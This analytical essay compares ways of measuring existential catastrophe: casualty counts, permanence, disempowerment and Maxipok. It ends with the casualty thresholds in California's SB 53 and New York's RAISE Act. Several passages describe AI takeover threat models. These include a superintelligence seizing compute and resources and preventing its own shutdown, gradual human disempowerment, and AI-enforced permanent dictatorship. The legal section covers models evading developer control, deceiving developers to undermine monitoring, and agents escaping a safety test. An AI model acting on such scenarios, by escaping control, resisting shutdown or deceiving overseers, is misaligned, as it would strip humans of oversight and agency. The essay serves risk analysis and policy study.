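The 0.1-point reduction in the first step is the least certain number. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and they think it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They do not derive the figure from the effects of particular measures. Even if only present Americans count, though, the programme would break even at a reduction of just under 0.08 points, and Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate than 0.1. They also point out that the pandemic measures would pay for themselves by preventing outbreaks on the scale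 of COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars, so that part of the case does not depend on forecasting an unprecedented disaster.

They prefer this argument to the appeal to future generations because voters would not accept what that appeal implies. If the absence of future people were an overwhelming loss, governments would have to impose extreme sacrifices on the living for tiny reductions in existential risk.

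The calculation gives preventing extinction the same value as preventing a catastrophe from which humanity recovers, because it counts both as killing five billion people, the minimum. Using the actual death toll instead would change little, since extinction would then count at most 1.8 times as much as a war that kills five billion. This doesn't affect the decision whether to fund the whole programme, but it matters when a government has to choose between measures. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, nuclear war is more likely than an engineered pandemic to kill that many people, at 5 percent against 3 percent. But Ord thinks that nuclear war has only a 0.1 percent chance of being an existential catastrophe, which makes engineered pandemics thirty times as great an existential risk.

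The same difference appears with refuges, which are large, well-stocked shelters whose occupants could survive a catastrophe and rebuild civilisation. They would save at most a small portion of the people now alive, so they do poorly in a calculation based on deaths, even though humanity's future might depend on them. Shulman and Thornley would fund them from what citizens are willing to spend on their moral commitments. If each American contributed $5 a year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

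Shulman and Thornley argue that, with this addition, a government that followed cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave future generations overwhelming weight, because the best measures against existential risk also save many present lives and each further measure achieves less than the one before. This is plausible for laboratory safety and pathogen monitoring. They illustrate the claim with a graph whose exact positions they call provisional, so it remains a judgement about the available measures, not a measured result. The overlap between saving present lives and reducing existential risk also depends on existential catastrophes being deadly. Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI is for existential catastrophe, which could include a permanent loss of control in which few people die, but Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as a risk of five billion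 deaths.

### How laypeople compare the two steps

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber, 2019) tested Parfit's prediction that most people would disagree with his ranking. Its studies had a reported total of 2,507 participants from the British and American public and a group of UK students.

In the first study, about 78 percent of 183 Americans said that human extinction would be bad, and on average participants felt strongly that humanity must prevent it. When asked whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, they averaged 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. Those who agreed more strongly were also somewhat more likely to think extinction bad.

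For the main study, Schubert and colleagues changed Parfit's wording. They wrote "no catastrophe" in place of "peace", which has pleasant associations, and "a catastrophe" in place of "a nuclear war". Their smaller catastrophe killed 80 percent of people, not 99, because they wanted recovery to seem more plausible. They randomly assigned 1,251 British participants to one of five versions:

- The control version described no catastrophe, one that kills 80 percent of people and one that kills everyone.
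- The zebra version had the same percentages but the victims were the world's zebras.
- In the sterilisation version, 80 or 100 percent of people lost the ability to have children, and nobody was killed.
- The reminder version repeated the control outcomes and asked participants to consider the long-term consequences.
- The utopia version promised that humanity, if it survived, would go on for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness.

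Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the 100 percent catastrophe worst, 83 percent of the control group, then said which step was the greater increase in badness. Schubert and colleagues describe a participant who chose the step from 80 to 100 percent as finding extinction "uniquely bad". They repeated the whole study with 855 Americans, and the control and utopia versions with 196 Oxford students. They also gave those two versions to 71 people, recruited through an effective altruism newsletter and online groups, who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

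| Share who found extinction uniquely bad | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked | not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | not asked | not asked |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | not asked | not asked |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

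In the samples from the public, every change of version raised the share significantly, except that the ten-point rise for sterilisation among Americans just missed the usual threshold (P = 0.059). Among people committed to reducing existential risk, the difference between the two versions was not significant, but only 65 of them answered the question, and nearly all gave the same answer in either version.

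The percentages exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, including about a third of the students in the control group. These exclusions do not explain the main pattern. If all the excluded British participants are counted as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the shares who do find it uniquely bad are still 19 percent for the control version, 39 percent for the reminder and 67 percent for utopia.

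Replacing Parfit's 99 percent with 80 percent should have made it easier to agree with him. If recovery is certain, the 80 percent catastrophe means the loss of 0.8N lives, and going on to extinction means the loss of a further 0.2N + F, where N is the current population and F is the number of future lives that extinction would prevent. The second loss is greater when F exceeds 0.6N, or 4.9 billion lives with today's population. With Parfit's 99 percent, F would have to exceed 8 billion. Recovery is also more plausible when a fifth of humanity survives. Laypeople shown Parfit's figures would therefore probably have agreed with him even less often, although Schubert and colleagues did not test this.

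### Neglect of the future or an effect of the prompt

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering and neglect what comes later. If this is right, the control answers are poor evidence for the view that the deaths are most of the loss, because participants had not considered the alternative. The evidence for neglect is weaker than the size of the shifts suggests.

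Three of the four changes altered the case itself. Losing the ability to have children is a smaller harm than dying, so the immediate damage is smaller in the sterilisation version. Suppose sterilisation is a fraction s as bad as death. Extinction is then the greater step when F exceeds 0.6sN, a lower threshold than 0.6N, so someone who had already weighed both the deaths and the future carefully could still change their answer. The promise of utopia has the same effect because it makes F larger. Unlike the control version, the utopia version also mentions that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. People are used to thinking about conservation in terms of species, so in the zebra version they may care less about individual animals and more about the survival of the species.

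Only the reminder kept the described outcomes the same. It raised the share by 27 points in Britain and 21 in the United States. However, it also told participants that humanity could recover even if many people died. Anyone who had assumed that losing 80 percent of the population would end civilisation had a good reason to change their answer, because they would have been mistaken about recovery, not about the importance of the future. The instruction to consider "the long-term consequences" was also in bold type, which may have hinted at the answer the researchers expected. A fair test would need a matching reminder about the victims, which none of the five versions included.

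In a blog post about the study, Schubert concluded more cautiously that laypeople's views on extinction may be relatively unstable, partly because most people have thought little about it. That instability is as much a reason to doubt the answers given after a prompt as the control answers. Participants who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, which gives some support to the idea that the view grows with reflection. The views of people committed to reducing existential risk also fit that idea, but these people may simply have taken up the cause because they already found extinction uniquely bad.

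Half of the British participants who read the reminder, and 61 percent of the Americans, still thought the first 80 percent of deaths was the greater step. Neglect cannot easily explain their answer. Even with utopia guaranteed, 23 percent of the British participants and 33 percent of the Americans gave it. But the majority who changed sides when utopia was guaranteed can hardly believe that a lost future counts for nothing. Most laypeople seem to hold a further-loss view in Torres's sense, in which the size of the loss depends on how good they expect the future to be.

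Later research has also examined how highly people prioritize preventing extinction. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024), in *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, report five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China. People wanted society to spend far more on preventing extinction but considered it only one of several important issues. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and participants thought it would have to be around 30 percent before prevention became the highest priority. Someone who accepted Bostrom's valuation of the future would make prevention the highest priority at a far lower probability.

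Coleman and colleagues also found that giving people reasons did little to change how they ranked extinction against other issues. This gives some reason to doubt Shulman and Thornley, who cite the rise from 23 to 50 and 77 percent as a sign that longtermist arguments could persuade many more citizens to pay for refuges. A short prompt can change which of two imaginary catastrophes people think is worse without changing what they want their government to do. ORI plans nationally representative surveys and experiments on ways of communicating the risk as part of *The End of the World*, a project that began in May 2025. Those experiments could help separate neglect from the effect of a prompt if some messages stress the deaths and others stress the lost future.

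## The view that permanence matters rather than mortality

On this view, a catastrophe is existential because humanity never regains its prospects, which could happen with few deaths or none, so mortality is the wrong measure. Parfit and his critics, by contrast, both start from a war that kills billions of people and disagree about how much the last deaths add. The view is compatible with Parfit's ranking, since extinction is the clearest example of a permanent loss, but it also counts some outcomes in which nobody is killed as existential catastrophes.

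Even if existential catastrophe is defined to include these outcomes, showing that they could happen still requires explaining how people could lose control of their future without dying, and why they could never get it back.

### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. It describes how humanity could lose its influence even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state currently serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human work and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues consider the second reason more important. It is easy to overlook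 because every society so far has depended on people in this way.

Advanced AI could remove it in several steps:

1. Firms replace workers with AI systems, which work without rest and can be copied for the price of computing power. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose business to firms that don't.
2. Households lose their main source of income. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. As both shrink, companies have less reason to produce what people want.
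3. Governments get more of their tax revenue from AI profits and less from workers, so they have less need of their citizens. AI systems also take over the work of soldiers, police and officials, who could have refused an order.
4. AI systems create and select more of what people read and watch, and provide more of their company. In the past, ideologies that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. An ideology that AI systems can spread does not depend on human followers in the same way.
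5. Each of these losses makes the others harder to reverse. Companies that profit from automation can spend the money on lobbying and on shaping public opinion.

The obvious remedies can also shift the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people keep their purchasing power but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. The comparison only partly supports the third step, because oil states still need people to staff their armies and ministries.

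Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, but their share of economic and political influence falls towards zero. The economy grows, crime falls, and elections continue but decide less and less. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run industries outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and this could end in extinction.

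A casualty count would stay at zero during the relative stage. If the absolute stage followed, the count would eventually rise, perhaps to everyone alive, but by then people would have lost the means to stop the deaths.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

Ord describes an existential catastrophe as "the decisive moment of human history", but a slow loss of influence may have no such moment. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that researchers have focused too much on sudden events, and distinguishes two hypotheses about how AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

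According to the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligent system, one more capable than any human, causes the catastrophe. In a thought experiment of Bostrom's, developers tell such a system to make as many paperclips as possible. It can make more if it has more resources and if nobody switches it off. It takes over computing power, which helps it acquire everything else, and its control spreads through factories, power grids and markets. Each gain makes it harder for people to intervene, until they are dead or helpless.

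According to the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it never recovers. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake images and targeted propaganda have made it hard to agree on basic facts, and governments watch their citizens constantly. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Because people no longer trust governments or the news, nobody can organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

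In Kasirzadeh's scenario, surveillance, propaganda and unemployment determine whether society can recover from the cyberattack, yet each would rank low on a severity scale based on deaths. A healthier society might suffer similar immediate losses from the same attack and recover within a year. An observer who knew only how many people the blackouts had killed could not tell the two cases apart. The scenario does end in mass death, so it is not an example of an existential catastrophe without mass death.

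Her argument is weaker on permanence. She answers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could become global, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh include only feedback that makes matters worse, so that in their accounts society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. In his view, people respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could therefore produce mass movements, new laws or violent conflict long before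 the technology can displace everyone.

The charge is somewhat overstated. Kulveit and colleagues spend a section on why governments, markets and culture might fail to keep one another in check, and the citizens in Kasirzadeh's account do resist surveillance, although governments respond by watching them more closely. But neither account shows that resistance has to fail, and Kulveit and colleagues think it is still possible to intervene. Jedlička's point is also relevant to how deadly the process would be. If people fought to keep their influence, they might be less likely to lose it, but the process might no longer be bloodless.

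### A dictatorship that obedient AI keeps in power

Humanity could also lose control of its future to a few of its own members. This could happen even with AI systems that remain under human control, if they obey the wrong person.

Dictatorships have so far been temporary partly because dictators die and partly because they need other people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have relied on people to run their security services and have had to fear coups and uprisings. An AI-run security service could remove both of these limits by detecting opposition early and never refusing an order.

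MacAskill and Assadi (2026) explain in *Beyond Existential Risk* how such a regime might outlast its founder. They expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, to make it possible to enforce a constitution indefinitely. Human officials and their successors may change their minds, but a digital enforcer could store exact copies of itself in many places and compare itself with the original to check that its goals had not changed. Whoever controlled the whole world when this became possible could make their preferred system of government effectively permanent, which is an example of lock-in.

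A seizure of power can have permanent results even if the power is at first only temporary. In one example, a dictator secures power for only ten years, uses that time to find ways of holding on for another twenty, and is still in power when AGI arrives. During the first decade, the regime would look like an ordinary dictatorship.

The death toll gives little indication of whether a catastrophe is permanent. A dictator could come to power through a war that killed millions or a coup that killed nobody, and the regime could last equally long either way. Many past regimes killed enormous numbers of people and then fell.

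However, a permanent dictatorship is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi note that its value would depend on what the dictator wanted, and could lie anywhere between the worst and the best possible. A ruler who used absolute power to create a free and flourishing society, and then gave it up, would not have destroyed humanity's potential. To be an existential catastrophe, a permanent outcome also has to be bad, or at least much worse than what people could otherwise have had.

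### Survival, capacity and agency

If deaths cannot distinguish these outcomes, a scale needs other dimensions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 preprint by Sienicki and Sienicki, proposes three: human survival, the capacity to sustain a civilisation, and agency, or meaningful influence over that civilisation's direction. Their existential endpoints are extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, respectively.

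The endpoints can overlap, and none has to come first. Sienicki and Sienicki do not combine the three dimensions into a single score. They express agency as a number between 0 and 1 but have no method for measuring it, so the number only indicates which direction is better.

Their main argument against using mortality alone is that a large and healthy population could be permanently disempowered, while a catastrophe with an extraordinary death toll could leave survivors who are able to rebuild. Two disasters might also do equal damage but lead to very different futures if only one permanently destroyed the knowledge and organisation needed for reconstruction.

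Proponents of this view set a demanding standard for permanent disempowerment. People can depend on a machine without losing control of it, as long as they can still challenge its decisions, change its objectives or replace it. Disempowerment is permanent only once they have lost both this control and every realistic way of restoring it. Much of what Kulveit and colleagues describe, such as firms delegating purchasing decisions to AI systems, would not meet this standard by itself.

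Sienicki and Sienicki also show how to account for existential risks that involve no disaster. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, E any of the three existential endpoints, and Q the probability of avoiding all three if the catastrophe happens. The total probability of an existential outcome is then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C).

The first term covers futures with both a catastrophe and an existential outcome. The second covers futures in which humanity permanently loses its potential without such a catastrophe, for example through gradual disempowerment.

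Suppose that the probability of a catastrophe is 10 percent, that humanity would avoid all three endpoints after a catastrophe in nine cases out of ten, and that the probability of an existential outcome without a catastrophe is 2 percent. Catastrophes then contribute 10 percent × 0.1, or 1 percent, to a total existential risk of 3 percent, so a study of catastrophes alone would miss two thirds of the risk.

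The size of the second term depends on how the analyst defines a catastrophe. If C means any event that kills at least 10 million people, the second term includes every permanent loss with a lower death toll. Shulman and Thornley in effect set this term to zero for AI, because they treat all of Ord's 10 percent as a risk of five billion deaths.

The split also prevents a mistake about recovery. If a safety programme cuts the probability of a recoverable catastrophe from 9 to 4 percent, and that of an existential one from 1 to 0.8 percent, both risks fall. But the share of catastrophes in which humanity avoids an existential outcome also falls, from 90 to 83 percent, because the programme is better at preventing the milder ones. Someone who looked only at Q might conclude that the world had become less safe.

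None of this is evidence that the second term is large. The equation follows from the rules of probability, and Sienicki and Sienicki offer no estimates for its terms. They stress that evidence for one step of a scenario, such as growing dependence on AI, does not establish the later steps. Anyone who claims that disempowerment is likely still has to explain why people would fail to notice, object and change course.

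### Recognising a permanent loss

Greaves points out that an observer cannot be certain soon after a takeover whether it will last. One objection to using permanence as the measure is therefore that it seems useless for deciding what to do now, because it can be confirmed only in the distant future.

Sienicki and Sienicki accept that people who have not recovered by some date may still recover later, and that an assessment ending at that date should report only that they have not recovered by then. In their view, a claim of permanence needs a reason why recovery would stay out of reach. That reason can be available early. For example, if a regime's power rests on an army of obedient machines that copy themselves, its opponents can judge, without waiting a thousand years, that it will probably last.

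MacAskill and Assadi similarly count a civilisation as locked in when it has entered a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or has started on a path towards one. This definition makes permanence a matter of probability at the time, which people can estimate and get wrong, like any other forecast.

Researchers can also measure how much influence people still have. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the scale of their unsupervised spending, and how much of what people read and watch they produce. For politics, they propose measuring how complex legislation has become and whether democratic procedures still affect outcomes. These indicators would detect a loss of influence that a casualty count would miss. But they measure how much influence people have now, not whether people could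 recover what they have lost. A society could hand most of its economy to AI systems and keep the power to take it back, or lose that power while the indicators still looked moderate.

Some people doubt that anything short of extinction could be permanent. They think the effects of dictatorships, world wars and changes in values fade over the long run, however momentous these seem at the time. If so, disempowerment and tyranny would be long but recoverable catastrophes, and only extinction would be existential.

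MacAskill and Assadi reject this because of the digital enforcer, which has no historical precedent, and because of space settlement. Star systems are so far apart that their owners might be able to defend them even against a much stronger attacker, so the first division of territory could last indefinitely, along with the values of the first settlers. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. They base this judgement on what the technology might allow, and it is hard to confirm or refute from history. An enforcer that kept learning might also come to interpret its instructions differently, even if it carefully preserved the original text.

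They also object that if only the survival of civilisation matters, as the sceptics hold, it should not matter much who carries it on. If AI systems killed all eight billion humans and then built a civilisation of their own, they would have preserved a civilisation that humans started. The sceptics would then have to say that the worst had not happened.

### Living well without control

Another objection is that disempowerment may not belong in the same class as extinction. People could have high incomes, good health and interesting lives while AI systems make the important decisions. Most people today already have almost no influence over the direction of civilisation, and few would say that this ruins their lives.

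Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this. They compare future human culture with the culture of Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art and traditions are in some ways more vibrant than ever, although these peoples have little influence over the states they live in. They describe a culture in which AI systems do most of the creating as "not obviously bad in and of itself". But they argue that relative disempowerment would be an enormous loss of human potential even if living standards never fell. People could no longer direct the world's resources towards their own ends, and almost all economic activity might eventually serve purposes unrelated to them.

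The size of this loss depends on what people would otherwise have done with the resources. A comfortable population that remained on Earth for a billion years could still include all of the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's most conservative estimate. It would lose only the much larger future that he thinks might be possible in space or on computers. Someone who gives little weight to that larger future has to say that the harm is the loss of control itself. On a person-affecting view, comfortable disempowerment is bad only to the extent that it leaves actual people worse off than they could have been.

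A more practical reply is that the comfort might not last. Kulveit and colleagues liken disempowered humans to cattle on an industrial farm, which are fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Past societies that failed to meet basic needs eventually broke down because they could not function without their people. An AI-run economy would not have this limit, because it could function without them. People might live well for centuries, but only for as long as it suited someone or something else. This reply gives a reason to expect that disempowerment would not stay comfortable, but it does not show that comfortable disempowerment is as bad as extinction.

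What the AI systems would do with the future also matters. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a superintelligent AI that takes control and preserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have preserved giant pandas, while creating a future of almost no value. They count this as an existential catastrophe. If the AI systems instead built a rich civilisation of conscious, happy minds, the verdict would depend on whose potential counts. Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include those minds. Ord's refers to humanity, and Kasirzadeh deliberately follows him.

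Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that calling disempowerment existential involves judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count. No measurement can settle these judgements. Two people could agree on every fact about a comfortable, AI-run world and still disagree about whether anything terrible had happened, though they would be much less likely to disagree if the AI systems had enslaved everyone.

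### Permanent losses of different sizes

So far, the argument has been about which outcomes belong in the existential category. MacAskill and Assadi question whether two categories are enough.

MacAskill and Assadi argue against a rule of thumb that Bostrom calls Maxipok. The rule is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", which is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. It treats all OK outcomes alike, which makes sense if almost every future is either very good or close to worthless. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential risk would be less useful if there were many plausible futures whose value varied continuously.

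To test the rule, they divide the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, with the value of a catastrophe set at zero. The subscript b stands for the baseline, in which nobody acts, and x for the action. The change in expected value is

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b).

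The first part is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs.

They then consider a world in which small terrorist groups can make biological weapons capable of killing everyone. Governments could cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to 0 by forming a strong world government. But this would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5 percent less valuable at all later times.

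If the future without a world government has a value of 1, then P_b is 0.99 and K_b is 1. With the government, P_x is 1 and K_x is 0.95.

- The existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01.
- The trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.
- The total is −0.04, so expected value falls from 0.99 to 0.95.

Maxipok implies choosing the world government because it eliminates the existential risk, although this is the worse choice. Counting expected deaths implies the same choice. With eight billion people alive, removing a 1 percent risk of extinction saves 80 million lives in expectation, and the loss of freedom kills nobody. The two methods give different answers about disempowerment, but here both give the wrong answer because they leave out permanent losses that are neither deadly nor drastic.

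The 5 percent is a stipulation, and the conclusion depends on it. The table shows what happens with other losses.

| Permanent loss of value | Expected value with the government | Expected value without it | Better choice | Choice under Maxipok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.99 | form it | form it |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.99 | do not form it | form it |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.99 | do not form it | depends on whether half is "drastic" |
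| 95% | 0.05 | 0.99 | do not form it | do not form it |

Maxipok gives the wrong answer whenever the loss is more than 1 percent but too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The width of that range depends on what "drastic" means. *Against Maxipok*, a summary by Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, describes a drastic loss as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction. By that standard even a 50 percent loss would not qualify, and the rule would be wrong for most sizes of loss.

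### Whether futures divide sharply

The errors would matter little if losses in the middle of the scale were very rare. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to think they are, and reject or doubt each one.

Perhaps any reasonably good civilisation will eventually discover what is right and do it. But people might learn what is right and not care, and a dictator might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. A related argument is that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves, so even those with only a weak wish to do good would end up spending most of their money on it. Their ideas about the good might be mistaken, though, and they might spend it all on temples to a favourite god.

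Value may also have an upper limit that most surviving civilisations would come close to reaching. A future with a hundred billion free and happy people might already have most of the value that any future could. MacAskill and Assadi find this intuitive but argue that badness has no matching limit, since a world full of suffering seems about ten times worse if it contains ten times as many victims. Futures could then range from very good to extremely bad without falling into two groups.

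Finally, the best use of resources might be thousands of times better than any ordinary use, which would make any future without it nearly worthless by comparison. They take no position on whether this is true.

Even if it were true, different groups might divide up space among themselves. If one group used its share in the best way and the others wasted theirs, the total value could be 10, 40 or 70 percent of the maximum, depending on how much territory the first group had. This is their strongest argument against Dichotomy, because it shows how intermediate futures could arise without assuming anything unusual about value. It works best when there are only a few groups. With many thousands, good and bad uses might average out, and the total would vary less.

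Their last argument is that nobody knows which of these theories is correct. Someone who gives some credence to both a sharply divided future and a continuous one should, overall, expect a range of values with plenty of probability in the middle. They accept that this does not follow automatically, since the stakes might be much higher if the future is divided.

One reply to MacAskill and Assadi is that they have refuted a stronger claim than anyone needs. A rule of thumb can have exceptions, so a single counterexample cannot show that people should abandon it. MacAskill and Assadi would also need to offer a better rule that people could follow. A weaker division might also survive, because most outcomes that could be locked in and would move humanity away from the best futures might reduce the value of the future by more than 90 percent, which would make them existential catastrophes too.

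In the world government example, this would mean that permanent authoritarian control probably reduces the future's value by far more than 5 percent. If the reduction were 90 percent, expected value would fall from 0.99 to 0.10. Anyone following Maxipok would then oppose the government, because forming it would be an existential catastrophe. The weaker claim allows for exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't.

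The weaker division is an intuition, and nobody has shown that most lock-ins would be this bad, though MacAskill and Assadi have not shown that moderate lock-ins are common either. Their example proves that a two-category scale can lead to a bad decision, but it doesn't establish how often that would happen.

They propose replacing existential catastrophe with a broader category, "grand challenges", meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. On Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, 0.1 percent is 10 trillion lives, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive. A small but permanent flaw in a world constitution could therefore matter more than the deaths of everyone now alive, if those deaths somehow left the future intact.

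Using such a scale would require people to agree on how good different futures are, which they do not. Two categories are more practical because they require less agreement. The United States and China might agree to avoid anything that would end the world or leave both of them permanently powerless, even though they could never agree on which constitution would make the future 5 percent better.

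## The view that a low casualty threshold is enough

An event that kills everyone also kills more than 50 people, so a law that covers any AI system capable of killing more than 50 people also covers one capable of ending humanity. Legislators therefore don't have to decide whether the last one percent of deaths is worse than the first 99 percent, whether people who are never born lose anything, or how much of its potential humanity can lose before the loss is existential. Someone who agrees with Parfit and someone who agrees with Finneron-Burns could vote for the same law.

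Courts can also apply a casualty threshold, because a judge can hear evidence about how many people an accident killed or injured. If the law referred to existential catastrophe instead, the judge would have to rule on whether the survivors or their descendants would ever recover. Greaves points out that even an observer soon after the event might be unable to tell.

The argument extends to probabilities. Extinction is one of the ways in which more than 50 people can die, so

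P(extinction) ≤ P(more than 50 deaths).

A developer who shows that a model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing more than 50 people has also shown, without studying extinction, that its chance of causing extinction is below 1 in 10,000, because extinction would kill more than 50 people. This does not establish whether a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction is low enough.

A low threshold may also give earlier warning. Accidents that kill dozens of people are probably more common than accidents that kill millions, and regulators who investigate the small ones can learn how a large one might happen. This helps only if smaller accidents of the same kind come before the worst disasters, and an engineered pandemic, for example, might happen without any.

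Extinction was among the concerns behind California's threshold of 50. Shortly before the bill became law, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed it in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). In discussing loss of control, the analysis cites a statement by AI experts and company heads that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk has no separate provision for extinction.

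### The thresholds in California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The full text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

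- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new model, and send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law allows developers to set several tiers of threshold in their frameworks, so they could treat extinction separately, but they do not have to.

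When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, it defined "critical harm" as at least 100 people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. In March 2026, she signed amendments that replaced this definition with California's, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same threshold of more than 50 people and covers the same three kinds of conduct as California's law. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

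California's legislators also considered a threshold of more than 100 people, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft. The choice between 50 and 100 makes no difference for extinction, which would exceed both. New York made a more important change to the consequences of crossing the threshold. The original Act banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban, and Cooley notes that the law now focuses on transparency and reporting, as California's does.

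A developer whose model might kill 51 people therefore has the same legal duties and faces the same maximum penalties as one whose model might kill all 8.2 billion. Those penalties are $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Defenders of a low threshold can reply that it is acceptable because the duties it triggers are light. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach". A threshold of 50 deaths would be hard to justify if crossing it meant a ban, since air travel also carries a foreseeable risk of accidents that kill more than 50 people. But a single threshold imposes the same duties however many people could die, and duties light enough to suit an accident with 51 deaths may be far too light for extinction.

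### Catastrophes that do not cross the threshold

Anything that kills everyone passes a threshold of 50 deaths, but SB 53 also requires a single incident and one of the three kinds of conduct, and extinction would not necessarily meet those conditions. The absolute disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe could eventually kill everyone through ordinary purchases of land and energy, with no single incident responsible, no crime and no AI system evading its owner's control. The accumulating harms that Kasirzadeh describes are also hard to fit into the definition, because each might fall below the threshold.

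Permanent disempowerment without deaths is a bigger gap, though the $1 billion alternative covers some cases. If an AI system escaped its developer's control and seized several billion dollars' worth of data centres, that would probably meet the definition even if nobody was hurt. A dictator whose AI systems obeyed him would be harder to cover, because the systems would not have evaded their user's control and the law excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

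The list of "critical safety incidents" that developers must report has a similar gap. Loss of control of a frontier model is on the list only if it causes death or bodily injury. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opponents' concerns by narrowing some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". If AI agents escaped from a safety test and broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone, this loss of control would not meet the requirement of death or bodily injury.

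Another category covers some cases without injuries. A developer must report a model that deceives it in order to undermine its controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Since the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage, the casualty threshold still applies indirectly.

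Reporting deadlines are 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours in both states when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reports can help prevent extinction only if an earlier incident gives a warning, because nobody would be left to file or read one afterwards. Otherwise, protection has to come from the duties that apply to foreseeable risks. The casualty threshold is harder to apply to these duties because a court would have no deaths to count and would have to judge whether a risk of more than 50 deaths was foreseeable and material. That is still easier than judging whether a risk of permanent collapse was foreseeable, which would also require predicting what survivors could rebuild.

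### OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions

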